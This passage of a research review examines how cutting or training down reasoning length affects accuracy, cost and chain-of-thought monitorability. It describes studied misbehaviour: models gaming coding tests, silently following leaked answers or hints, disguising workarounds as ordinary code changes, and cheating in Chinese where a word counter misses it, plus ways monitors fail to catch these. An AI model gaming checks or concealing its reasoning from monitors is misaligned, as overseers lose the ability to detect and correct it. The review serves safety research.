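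At that 5% limit, on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, a learned stopping rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than a single fixed budget. Its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full thinking. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved more on average. Changing the permitted loss changed which method saved more tokens in 8 of 15 settings, and so did changing the number of tokens counted for a forced answer. On a server running Qwen3-8B, the average response time fell in proportion to the tokens generated.

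### Announcing the limit

Under all of these rules, the model gets no warning that its thinking will be cut off. Stating the limit in the prompt seems natural, since a person who knows that an exam ends in ten minutes will write down an answer in time.

Carlon and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B to reason concisely within a stated number of tokens. The prompt typically made traces 12% to 17% shorter, but the number hardly mattered. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA only grew from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Fewer than 2% of GPQA traces stayed within the tightest limit. When the same cut was applied to prompted and unprompted traces, their accuracy differed by two points or less in either direction.

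They also tested whether it helps to state the real limit instead of a different one. Stating the real limit changed accuracy by −0.2 points with one prompt and +0.1 with another, both indistinguishable from zero. A probe could read the exact limit from the model's activations at the end of the prompt with over 90% accuracy, but it mostly did no better than chance on activations during the reasoning.

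Other models behave similarly. Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1-32B could not reliably count tokens even after training on stated limits. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained to follow a budget largely ignore one in the prompt.

An instruction with no number in it did better. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. With a cut at 512 tokens, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the share of questions the model finished correctly before the cut rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy on forced answers also rose by 2.7 points on questions where the model was still thinking at the cut both with and without the instruction, so the instruction changed the reasoning as well as the stopping point. With a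 cut at 2,048 tokens, the gain was only one point and could have been due to chance.

### Lower effort

Effort settings are more likely to work than a stated number because developers train models to respond to them. Carlon and colleagues compared the low, medium and high settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. They cut each high-effort trace to the length of the low- or medium-effort trace for the same question. Answers from the lower setting were more accurate than those from the cut traces in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

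That comparison favours lower effort because it usually compares a finished low-effort trace with an unfinished high-effort one. To find the source of the advantage, Carlon and colleagues also cut every trace at 512 tokens and grouped the questions by which traces had finished. For example, suppose that on 50 of 100 questions only the low-effort trace has finished, and low effort gets 35 right while high effort gets 23. On the other 50, neither trace has finished, and low effort gets 25 right while high effort gets 24. Low effort then leads by 13 points, 12 of which come from finishing sooner.

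The real results were similar. Questions that only the lower-effort setting had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to its advantage, while questions on which both settings were still thinking contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points. The early advantage of lower effort therefore comes mostly from finishing sooner, with little sign that its reasoning is better per token. High effort can still be more accurate when it has time to finish.

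At lower effort, the model also gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of its finished answers, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% for high-effort traces cut at the same length. A system that retries a question at high effort whenever the first answer looks uncertain would probably miss many of these errors.

High effort may bring little benefit on questions that mostly require knowing a fact, even without a deadline. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. A larger thinking budget raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by less than 2%. But very small budgets lowered accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% on short factual questions when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024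 tokens, because the smaller budget often left their reasoning incomplete.

### Choosing a rule

The best choice under a fixed deadline depends mostly on how many traces will finish in time. If few will and the model can answer the questions directly, turning thinking off works best, as on GSM8K with 512 tokens. On harder questions, low effort or an instruction to answer early works better. In either case, the operator should reserve enough tokens to force an answer from any trace still running.

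Anyone who wants a lower token bill has to decide how many tokens a right answer is worth. In Zhou and colleagues' test of a 1.5B model, stopping on answer agreement saved 1,183 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, which is about 10,000 tokens saved for each right answer lost. With the earlier examples' penalty of 0.0001 points per token, the rule would only just break even. ThinkBrake did much better on Qwen3-14B, saving 16% of the thinking tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy on average. Because the cheapest rule varies with the workload, a fixed budget is a sensible baseline, and a more complex rule is worth adopting only if it saves more on the operator's own questions after counting its forced answers. Customers of hosted models can rarely run such rules and will usually have to compare effort settings instead.

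When accuracy matters most, the model should finish its reasoning at high effort and be forced to answer only if it gets stuck in a loop or reaches an output limit. *Does Thinking More always Help?* reports that leftover tokens are better used on separate attempts and a majority vote than on extending one trace with "Wait". Voting can also beat a single trace under a tight limit. In Nie and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a vote among five direct answers scored 76.6% with about 2,700 tokens in total, while one thinking trace with a limit of 4,096 scored 71.0% with about 2,600. But a vote among short answers is a poor substitute for letting the model finish, since the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% on the same benchmark with full thinking in Song and colleagues' tests.

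## What does a monitor lose when thinking is cut short?

Suppose a coding model writes a 4,000-token trace, and at token 2,500 it decides to detect the tests and return whatever output they expect. A monitor that reads the whole trace can catch this. If software ends the thinking at token 1,000 instead, the model may never think of cheating and may submit honest code that fails the tests, in which case the monitor has lost nothing. But the model may cheat anyway, and the evidence can go missing in several ways.

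Thinking may be cut off before the model writes the sentence that would have revealed the trick to a monitor. In that case, the model was already going to use the trick, and it still does so in its answer.

The trick may also be so easy that the model can carry it out without written reasoning. The computation then happens inside the network, and even a full trace might not have shown the trick.

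The model may instead work out the trick outside the trace, in its answer, in code comments or in a series of trial commands. A monitor that reads only the trace misses this, but one that reads everything may still catch it.

A low effort setting can have the same effects without any cut, because the model itself writes less.

### Monitorability at low and high effort

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI made the broadest measurements, building 13 evaluations of three types. In an intervention test, they change something in the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, they give the model a problem with few valid solutions and ask the monitor which one the model used. For a physics problem about the speed of a muon, experts listed three acceptable solutions, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. An outcome-property test uses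 tasks whose results reveal what the model did, such as programming tasks that it can pass only by cheating.

Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because nobody can tell whether a particular answer came from the hint. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a perfect sensitivity score. This is generous, because in their example the model actually follows the hint in 94% of those answers, and a monitor could miss about a quarter of the answers that came from the hint and still get a perfect score.

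Guan and colleagues ran several OpenAI models at different effort levels, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The monitor's G-mean², its true positive rate times its true negative rate, tended to rise as the traces got longer. At every effort level, monitors did better reading only the trace than reading only the actions. Guan and colleagues call monitorability "generally quite low" when monitors saw only actions or short traces, but found it quite high at medium to high effort.

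In one group of tasks, the model has no need to reason. Its tools fail or essential information is missing, and it misbehaves if it pretends to have finished. Guan and colleagues found truly unmonitorable cases in this group, which they attributed to how little reasoning the lie requires. In the other outcome-property tests, nearly all the missed cases they examined were labelling errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats most of these tests on a much stronger model. Astra was less monitorable from its trace than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, mostly because it wrote shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap was largest at medium effort, where Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's and it scored lower on almost every test.

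Comparing traces of equal length removes much, but not all, of the gap. Among longer traces, the two models were about equally easy to monitor for cheating in impossible programming tasks and for malicious side tasks. Astra remained harder to monitor on a medical test in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. The suggestion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of the suggestion. Among short traces, Astra was also harder to monitor on the programming tasks, partly because its traces tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol's were more open about bypassing the rule.

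Astra can also solve harder problems without any written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems each model could solve this way, expressed as a length of time, and got 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. OpenAI saw the same growth on tasks where the model must give a number immediately, with no room to reason in its answer or in tool calls. Models can therefore now solve fairly hard problems without the work appearing in a trace, and a low effort setting on a strong model may leave more computation unseen than the same setting did a year earlier.

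### Why length alone doesn't show what a cut does

These experiments all compared finished traces of different lengths and did not end any trace early. That comparison can overstate or understate what a monitor loses when a trace is cut short.

A low-effort trace is short but complete. The model may state its plan in the second line and stop, whereas the first 300 tokens of a high-effort trace may only restate the problem. Carlon and colleagues found that low-effort answers were far more accurate than answers from high-effort traces cut to the same length, mostly because the low-effort traces had finished. If the same is true of evidence of misbehaviour, a monitor loses more from a cut than the low-effort results suggest. But if models usually reveal a shortcut as soon as they notice it, the monitor could lose almost nothing when the second half of a trace is cut.

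Effort also changes the mix of cheats a monitor has to detect. Suppose a monitor catches half of all simple cheats and 90% of elaborate ones, whatever the effort. If 80 of 100 cheats are simple at low effort, it catches 40 + 18 = 58. If only 20 are simple at high effort, it catches 10 + 72 = 82. The detection rate rises by 24 points although neither kind of cheat has become easier to spot. G-mean² can't correct for this change in the mix, although it does correct for how often a model cheats.

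Yang, Wu and colleagues came closer to holding the model fixed in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They applied eight methods to Qwen3-4B, four that shorten its reasoning and four that extend it, and gave it questions with misleading cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Under methods with longer average outputs, the model tended to mention the cue more often (a correlation of 0.63), and the monitor tended to miss fewer cases where the model followed it.

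This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each method counts as one data point, there are only eight, and a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. One of the shortening methods also retrains the model, so its effect isn't due to the shorter output alone. And the escape rate is how often the model switches to the cued answer multiplied by how often the monitor fails to flag the switch. The model switched less often with longer outputs, so the escape rate could fall without any improvement in monitoring. For example, if the model goes from switching 30% of the time to 20%, and the monitor misses a tenth of the switches both times, the escape rate falls from 3% to 2%. The monitor was also hardly selective. Across the cue types, in about 49% of all cases, it flagged Qwen3-4B even though the model had kept its original answer.

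Models that write shorter traces aren't always harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a variant that drafts whole blocks of text at once instead of writing token by token. The variant wrote shorter traces on every monitorability test but was about as monitorable. Because the two models are so different, the comparison doesn't show how shortening either model's traces would affect its monitorability.

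### When the answer settles before the text shows it

*Reasoning Theater* does look inside individual traces. Boppana and colleagues tried three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of a trace. They trained probes, forced the model to answer immediately, and had a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far. The monitor could name one of the four options or reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one. The "N/A" option discouraged the monitor from solving the question itself.

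On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, all three improved gradually together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast the accuracies rise. If the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over the trace while the probe's climbs from 0.8 to 0.9, the slopes are 0.6 and 0.1, and the gap between them is 0.5.

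| Model and questions | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap nearly disappears on the hard questions. For GPT-OSS, it is still about half as large as on the easy ones, so the text can lag behind the model even on hard questions.

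Boppana and colleagues then ended the thinking once the probe was confident. This reduced token use by 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. A 1,000-token trace on a recall question would stop after about 200 tokens, often before a reader could tell which option the model would choose.

The missing 800 tokens may have been narration with no useful information, or they may have been the only text that would have let a monitor predict the answer.

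Several results favour the first reading. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced a reasoning model to answer at points throughout its traces on two sets of questions. The answer stopped changing before the end in 88% of traces on one set and 83% on the other, and in half of all traces it had settled within the first 36% of the thinking. Wrong answers often settled early too, and the model then kept checking them without changing them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the decision whether to comply with a request. It cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, and the decision hardly varied between continuations even at 20%.

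Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined traces from nine open-weight models step by step. They counted a model as committed once its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The activations and the text matched on only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the model kept writing out deliberation while its internal answer stayed the same.

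They tested whether these seemingly idle steps mattered by cutting each trace at one of them and, for comparison, at a random step. Over 2,088 comparisons, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher after the cut at the idle step. Part of that advantage may come from timing, since a random cut will often fall before the model has reached its answer. Timing is less of a concern in their other test, which replaced the text of idle steps with text from elsewhere. Accuracy changed by just 0.2 points, whereas replacing neighbouring steps hurt accuracy more.

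So a good deal of reasoning text probably is idle as far as the answer is concerned.

### Text that is idle for the answer but useful to a monitor

A monitor for misbehaviour checks more than the answer. Suppose a model takes option C from a leaked answer key in its first 100 tokens and later writes that it should present the choice as its own work. That later sentence doesn't change the answer, so every test above would classify it as idle, but it is the best evidence of misbehaviour in the trace.

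The experiments were not designed to detect such sentences. Boppana and colleagues' monitor predicted which option the model would choose, and that option appears in the answer anyway once the thinking ends. When thinking is cut short, the monitor loses the explanation, and it also loses warning time if the "answer" is an action such as deleting a database. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, and they used the probability of the correct answer to judge whether the model had committed. A model that had settled on a wrong answer because of a misleading hint would therefore count as uncommitted, even though a monitor should catch exactly this case.

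They do warn about monitors that read only text. Given the text alone, three language models judged 82% of the inspected cases to be a different kind of mismatch, in which the reasoning model settles on an answer at least two steps before stating it. The three models mostly failed to recognise idle continuation, because it looks like normal reasoning.

On hard questions, some of the later text also records real changes of mind. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot at some point. They did not reliably appear at the same time as the shifts, but a reader who sees them learns that the model was uncertain on that question.

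*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) suggests that early exit may remove the most text from the traces a monitor most needs to read. Its method, TRACE, assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task. It cuts each trace at several points, forces an answer at each, and records how often that answer passes the automatic check. The score is the area under the resulting curve. For example, an honest model's forced answers might pass 5%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the time at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace, for an area of 0.39. A model that found the answer in a leaked file might pass 60%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 90% of the time at the same points, for an area of 0.85. The paper treats a score higher than the model's score before training as a sign of cheating.

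An early-exit rule responds to the same pattern, because it ends the thinking when the answer looks settled, and an answer taken from a loophole settles early. The rule might therefore cut a cheating trace at perhaps a quarter of its length and let an honest one run nearly to the end. The operator would lose most of the text in which the model might have mentioned the loophole, but would see that a supposedly hard problem took suspiciously little thought. That clue is useful only if someone records where the rule stopped and knows how long such a problem should take. Even then, the thinking may have been short because the model already knew the answer.

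### What reaches the answer

If cutting a model's thinking short pushes reasoning into the answer, a monitor that reads the answer might lose little. Wei and colleagues found this shift when they cut models off in the middle stage of their thinking. The shift could help customers of hosted models, who can read the answer but not the raw trace.

If cutting thinking short moves the arithmetic into the answer, a monitor also needs the incriminating reasoning to move there. The closest evidence comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), in which 12 open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models chose the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases, and Young searched the thinking and the answer text separately for words related to the hint.

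| Where hint-related words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Hint-related words appeared in the thinking in 88% of the cases and in the answer in 33%. In 63% of the 9,222 cases where the thinking contained them, the answer did not. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint-related word, while Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer in only about a fifth of its cases. Models usually cited the professor in their answers, but when the hint was improperly obtained information, the related words appeared only in the thinking in 63% of cases.

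The word search probably exaggerates the difference. Its keywords include "source", "pattern", "sequence" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning about science, and thousands of tokens of thinking allow many more accidental matches than a short answer does. A match also doesn't show that a monitor would have concluded that the model was relying on the hint. Still, accidental matches can hardly explain why some models repeat the mention in the answer so much more often than others.

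A separate OpenAI result supports this. Researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the replies to a monitor. The replies improved monitoring, but the improvement was larger when the monitor also saw the reasoning behind them. The models were evidently more candid in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. On the medical test in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, its trace was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's even at equal length, but its final answers cited the patient's opinion more often. Monitors that saw only actions and answers therefore did better with Astra on that test. But monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, so its answers don't make up for its less revealing trace.

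The model chose when to stop thinking before giving each of these answers. A model interrupted partway through its thinking may explain itself more fully in the answer, because it still has reasoning to finish there, or it may write the same polished answer with less reasoning to support it. The GPT-6 Astra card mentions that reasoning can move into tool calls or the final output, but doesn't measure how much moves or whether a monitor can still use it.

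### The missing experiment

We found no study that cuts the same traces at different points and measures how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. TRACE comes closest, but it detects cheating from the answers the model is forced to give, and no monitor reads the cut traces.

The experiment would not be difficult with an open-weight model. Researchers would collect full traces on tasks where they can establish misbehaviour independently, such as programming tasks that the model can pass only by cheating. They would then test two conditions at several points in each trace, say 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. In the first, they would leave the run unchanged and show the monitor only the trace up to that point, to find out where the evidence is. In the second, they would insert the end marker at that point, sample several new answers, and check each one for cheating. The monitor would read these runs with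 and without the answer and tool calls.

Invented results for a cut at 25% show how the comparison would work.

| Run | What the monitor reads | Cheating runs | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut | whole trace and answer | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Uncut | first quarter of trace | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Uncut | first quarter and answer | 200 | 94 | 47% |
| Cut | trace | 120 | 54 | 45% |
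| Cut | trace and answer | 120 | 66 | 55% |

In this example, much of the evidence comes after the first quarter of the trace. Monitoring the answer as well as the trace raises the detection rate by 2 points in the uncut runs and 10 in the cut ones, which suggests that some of the reasoning that reveals cheating has moved into the answer. The cut prevents 80 cheats, presumably because the model had not yet thought of them, but the number the monitor misses rises from 40 to 54. An operator who looked only at the falling rate of cheating would think the cut had made the system safer.

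Repeating the counts for honest runs would give the false alarms needed to calculate g-mean². Adding low-effort traces of the same length would show whether asking a model to think less hides more or less from a monitor than interrupting it. Cutting traces where an early-exit rule would stop them would show whether such rules remove the most text from the traces of cheating models.

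## Does training a model to think briefly hide what drives its answers?

A length penalty applies to every token, including those that show the model took its answer from a hint. If the penalty is 0.001 points per token, leaving out a 20-token disclosure raises the score by 0.02 points without changing the answer, so training should gradually make such disclosures rarer.

Guan and colleagues point out that ordinary language could be compressed much further, so pressure to write less could also push a model towards a denser language that a monitor can't read. The limit on how much text a model can handle creates some of this pressure even without an explicit length penalty.

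But most experiments on trained brevity use mathematics problems that contain no leaked answers or misleading hints, so training never rewards the model for leaving out a mention of one. These experiments test whether a habit of brevity learned on mathematics carries over to such mentions, which puts less pressure on the model to omit them than the training in the example does.

### Rewards that favour short traces

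Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, retrained two small DeepSeek models with this reward:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the right answers to the same question. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With a mean of 2,000 tokens, a standard deviation of 500 and an α of 0.4, a right answer earns 0.89 points at 1,500 tokens and 0.71 at 2,500. With this α, a right answer always earns more than 0.6, so even a long one scores higher than a short wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that penalizing length only on right answers can make training more stable.

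With a length penalty of α = 0.1, the 7B model's average response on MATH-500 shrank from 4,044 tokens to 2,824, and its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.1%. With α = 0.4, it averaged 1,719 tokens and scored 83.3%. Asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page about fingers, number lines, binary, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic. After training with the stronger penalty, it answered in three sentences, and the text it left out would not have helped anyone monitoring it.

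Even a small α can put strong pressure on a model to think briefly. GRPO, the training algorithm, divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest attempt then has an advantage of (α/2)/(α/√12) = √3, whatever α is. Arora and Zanette left out this division because it made both length and accuracy drop sharply.

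Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three rules that apply length pressure in different ways:

- ThinkPrune cuts every training attempt at a fixed limit and gives 1 point if what remains contains the right answer.
- L1 adds an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to the prompt. It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts α for every token above or below the target.
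- The group length penalty, or GLP, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It adds β × (0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)) to the usual point for a right answer. A wrong answer can lose points this way but can't gain any.

The table shows how each rule scores four attempts at one problem, assuming a ThinkPrune limit of 4,000 tokens, an L1 target of 2,000 with an α of 0.0001, and a β of 0.4.

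| Attempt | ThinkPrune | L1 | GLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Adding a 20-token admission to the 1,000-token right answer would not change the reward under ThinkPrune. It would raise the L1 reward by 0.002 because the attempt is below its target, but would lower the reward of an attempt above the target by the same amount. GLP subtracts 0.002 for those tokens whenever the attempt is neither the shortest nor the longest in its group.

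Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied each rule to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per base model and 15 in all.

### Predicting a model's answers from its trace

They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, the model might judge whether a patient has diabetes. Three other language models receive that question and answer, then predict the first model's answer for a patient who differs only in genetic risk, once with the trace and once without it.

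faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the trace raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, a gain of 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, for a score of 38%.

The table gives the faithfulness score, followed by the model's consistency, which is how often it gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

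| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8%, 90.9% | 32.7%, 89.1% | 38.4%, 91.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6%, 91.3% | 29.0%, 87.9% | 38.5%, 91.5% |
| GLP | 33.1%, 90.9% | 23.0%, 84.9% | 29.7%, 88.8% |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6%, 89.4% | 24.6%, 88.0% | 21.5%, 84.7% |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4%, 89.3% | 24.3%, 87.1% | 21.3%, 84.4% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3%, 87.8% | 26.4%, 86.2% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

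Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The four exceptions were ThinkPrune on Olmo3-7B, and ThinkPrune, GLP and the shortest L1 target on Qwen3-8B. Some of these four models wrote far less than before. For example, GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and the model's faithfulness score rose.

Most of the loss of faithfulness came from models answering less consistently, rather than from changes in the text of their traces. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy, however informative the trace is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated the best possible score for any predictor given each model's inconsistency. The drop in that score accounted for more than half the loss of faithfulness in eight of the 11 settings. Across all 15, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes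 in consistency, but only at 0.46 with changes in length. Part of the stronger correlation is built in, because inconsistency lowers the best possible score by definition.

On a diabetes prediction task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the rest, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes 91% of the time for diabetic levels, about half the time for prediabetic ones and a quarter of the time for normal ones. It still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 77% to 12%. On a bank marketing task, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent, and its faithfulness score rose by about 20 points.

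L1 seems to have damaged the models in ways that length can't explain. On MATH-500, Olmo3-7B wrote about 1,400 tokens per trace both after GLP and after L1 with a target of 3,000, but it got 90% of the problems right after GLP and 67% after L1. Its trace length after L1 also changed little with the target, from 1,231 tokens at a target of 512 to 1,422 at a target of 3,000. The three L1 results for Olmo3-7B are therefore close to one result measured three times, so the count of 11 out of 15 makes the evidence look broader than it is.

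The traces did get worse where an observer most needs to know what the answer depends on, which is when the change to the question also changed the model's answer. In these cases, the original traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, the traces lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting what influenced an answer

For monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two sets of intervention tests, with a monitor that read only the trace.

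One set concerned sycophancy, which is adjusting an answer to please the user. The model had to help with a decision or give an opinion. The prompt contained either a summary of the user's preferences or material, such as emails and chat messages, from which the model could infer them. No trained model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below that of its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarizing the user's profile and then related the answer to it.

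The other set used 150 medical exam questions, each with an added sentence that named a wrong option and said, for example, that most colleagues believed it was correct. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained with an L1 target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The traces hid the influence in two ways. Under the 512-token target, when Qwen3-8B's answer followed the added sentence, the monitor judged that its trace had ignored that sentence 40% of the time, up from 6% originally. Qwen3-4B mentioned the colleagues but treated them as confirming a clinical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%. One example was: "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

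The contrast with sycophancy makes sense because a model that tailors advice to someone's politics needs to work out what that person thinks, and it does so in the trace. When answering a medical question, the model can take the option from the added sentence and justify it on clinical grounds without mentioning that sentence.

The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the traces than on how long they were afterwards. Olmo3-7B with a 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Olmo3-7B's traces had shrunk to 25% of their original length and Qwen3-8B's to 37%. Across all settings, the correlation between the loss and compression relative to the original model was 0.68. The effect of compression is hard to separate from the other damage that L1 did, because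 there were only three base models and the heaviest compression came mostly from L1.

The worst results also depend on the prompt. The same trained Qwen3-4B model lost little monitorability when the prompt set a target of 3,000, and lost it sharply only at the very low target of 512. Training made the model able to follow such a low target, but the loss is also partly an effect of low effort, and a developer could avoid it by not offering such short traces.

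Training could also strengthen the influence itself. Telling the original Qwen3-4B that most colleagues favoured an option raised the probability of that answer by 21 percentage points, compared with 31 for the model trained with a 512-token target. A monitor then has more influenced answers to catch and catches a smaller share of them, but g-mean² reflects only the second change. However, the trained models were no more sycophantic than the originals.

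### Mentioning a hint or depending on it

Other researchers disagree about how length penalties affect faithfulness, partly because they measure it differently. Arora and Zanette also tested their models on questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They searched the traces for words like "Stanford" and "professor" and found that stronger length penalties made traces less faithful by this measure.

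In early 2026, two other researchers rescored the same models, using a language model to check each trace for a statement that the answer depended on the hint. If a model wrote that the professor favours A but that it must think for itself, the trace would count as faithful in a word search but not under this rule. Faithfulness rose with the length penalty under the stricter measure. When the researchers counted mentions of the hint instead, they largely reproduced the original decline.

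Both results can be true of the same traces. Suppose a model follows a hint in 100 answers before training and in 100 answers after it:

| What the trace says | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the hint | 20 | 35 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to reason independently | 40 | 10 |
| Nothing about the hint | 40 | 55 |

Mentions fall from 60 to 45, while statements of dependence rise from 20 to 35. A monitor that assumes the traces are accurate would do better after training, but one that investigates every mention would do worse because it would have fewer to investigate.

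The two researchers also trained Qwen3-4B and an 8B Nemotron model themselves with the same kind of penalty. Admissions of dependence increased roughly in line with how much the traces shrank. The trained models were more faithful even at the same trace length, so the increase can't be explained only by training producing more short traces, which may have been more faithful to begin with. For the strongest penalty, that explanation left about 59% of the increase unaccounted for, and the researchers couldn't find the cause. The trained models were also more likely to admit using a hint when asked afterwards.

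Moving the hint from the beginning of the prompt to the middle or the end also greatly changed how often the models mentioned it, and the two researchers had to try several positions before they could match the published figures. A model's rates before and after training are therefore comparable if the hint stays in the same place, but the rates that different research groups report are not.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not always make a trace unfaithful. A trace has to compress a very complicated computation into a few paragraphs, so it may leave something out and still describe the rest accurately. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The objection is fair, but for a monitor whose job is to detect the hint, an incomplete trace can be as bad as a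 false one.

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used a strict rule in their medical tests, which didn't count passing mentions, and still found losses. But the results are closer than they first appear. The two researchers shortened Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. GLP shortened the output of a version of the same model to 16% on MATH-500, and most of the losses on the medical questions were 0.1 or less, except at the lowest L1 target. At similar compression, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a modest loss at most, while the two researchers found an improvement. The studies also used different hints and rewards.

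Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarize two more studies, whose results also differ. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized the number of words in the trace and found no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have missed most of that text. In *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (2026), Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks, where they penalized length above a fixed threshold. Their result shows that length penalties can reduce monitorability under some conditions, but toy tasks can't show how often those conditions arise.

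### Monitorability over a training run

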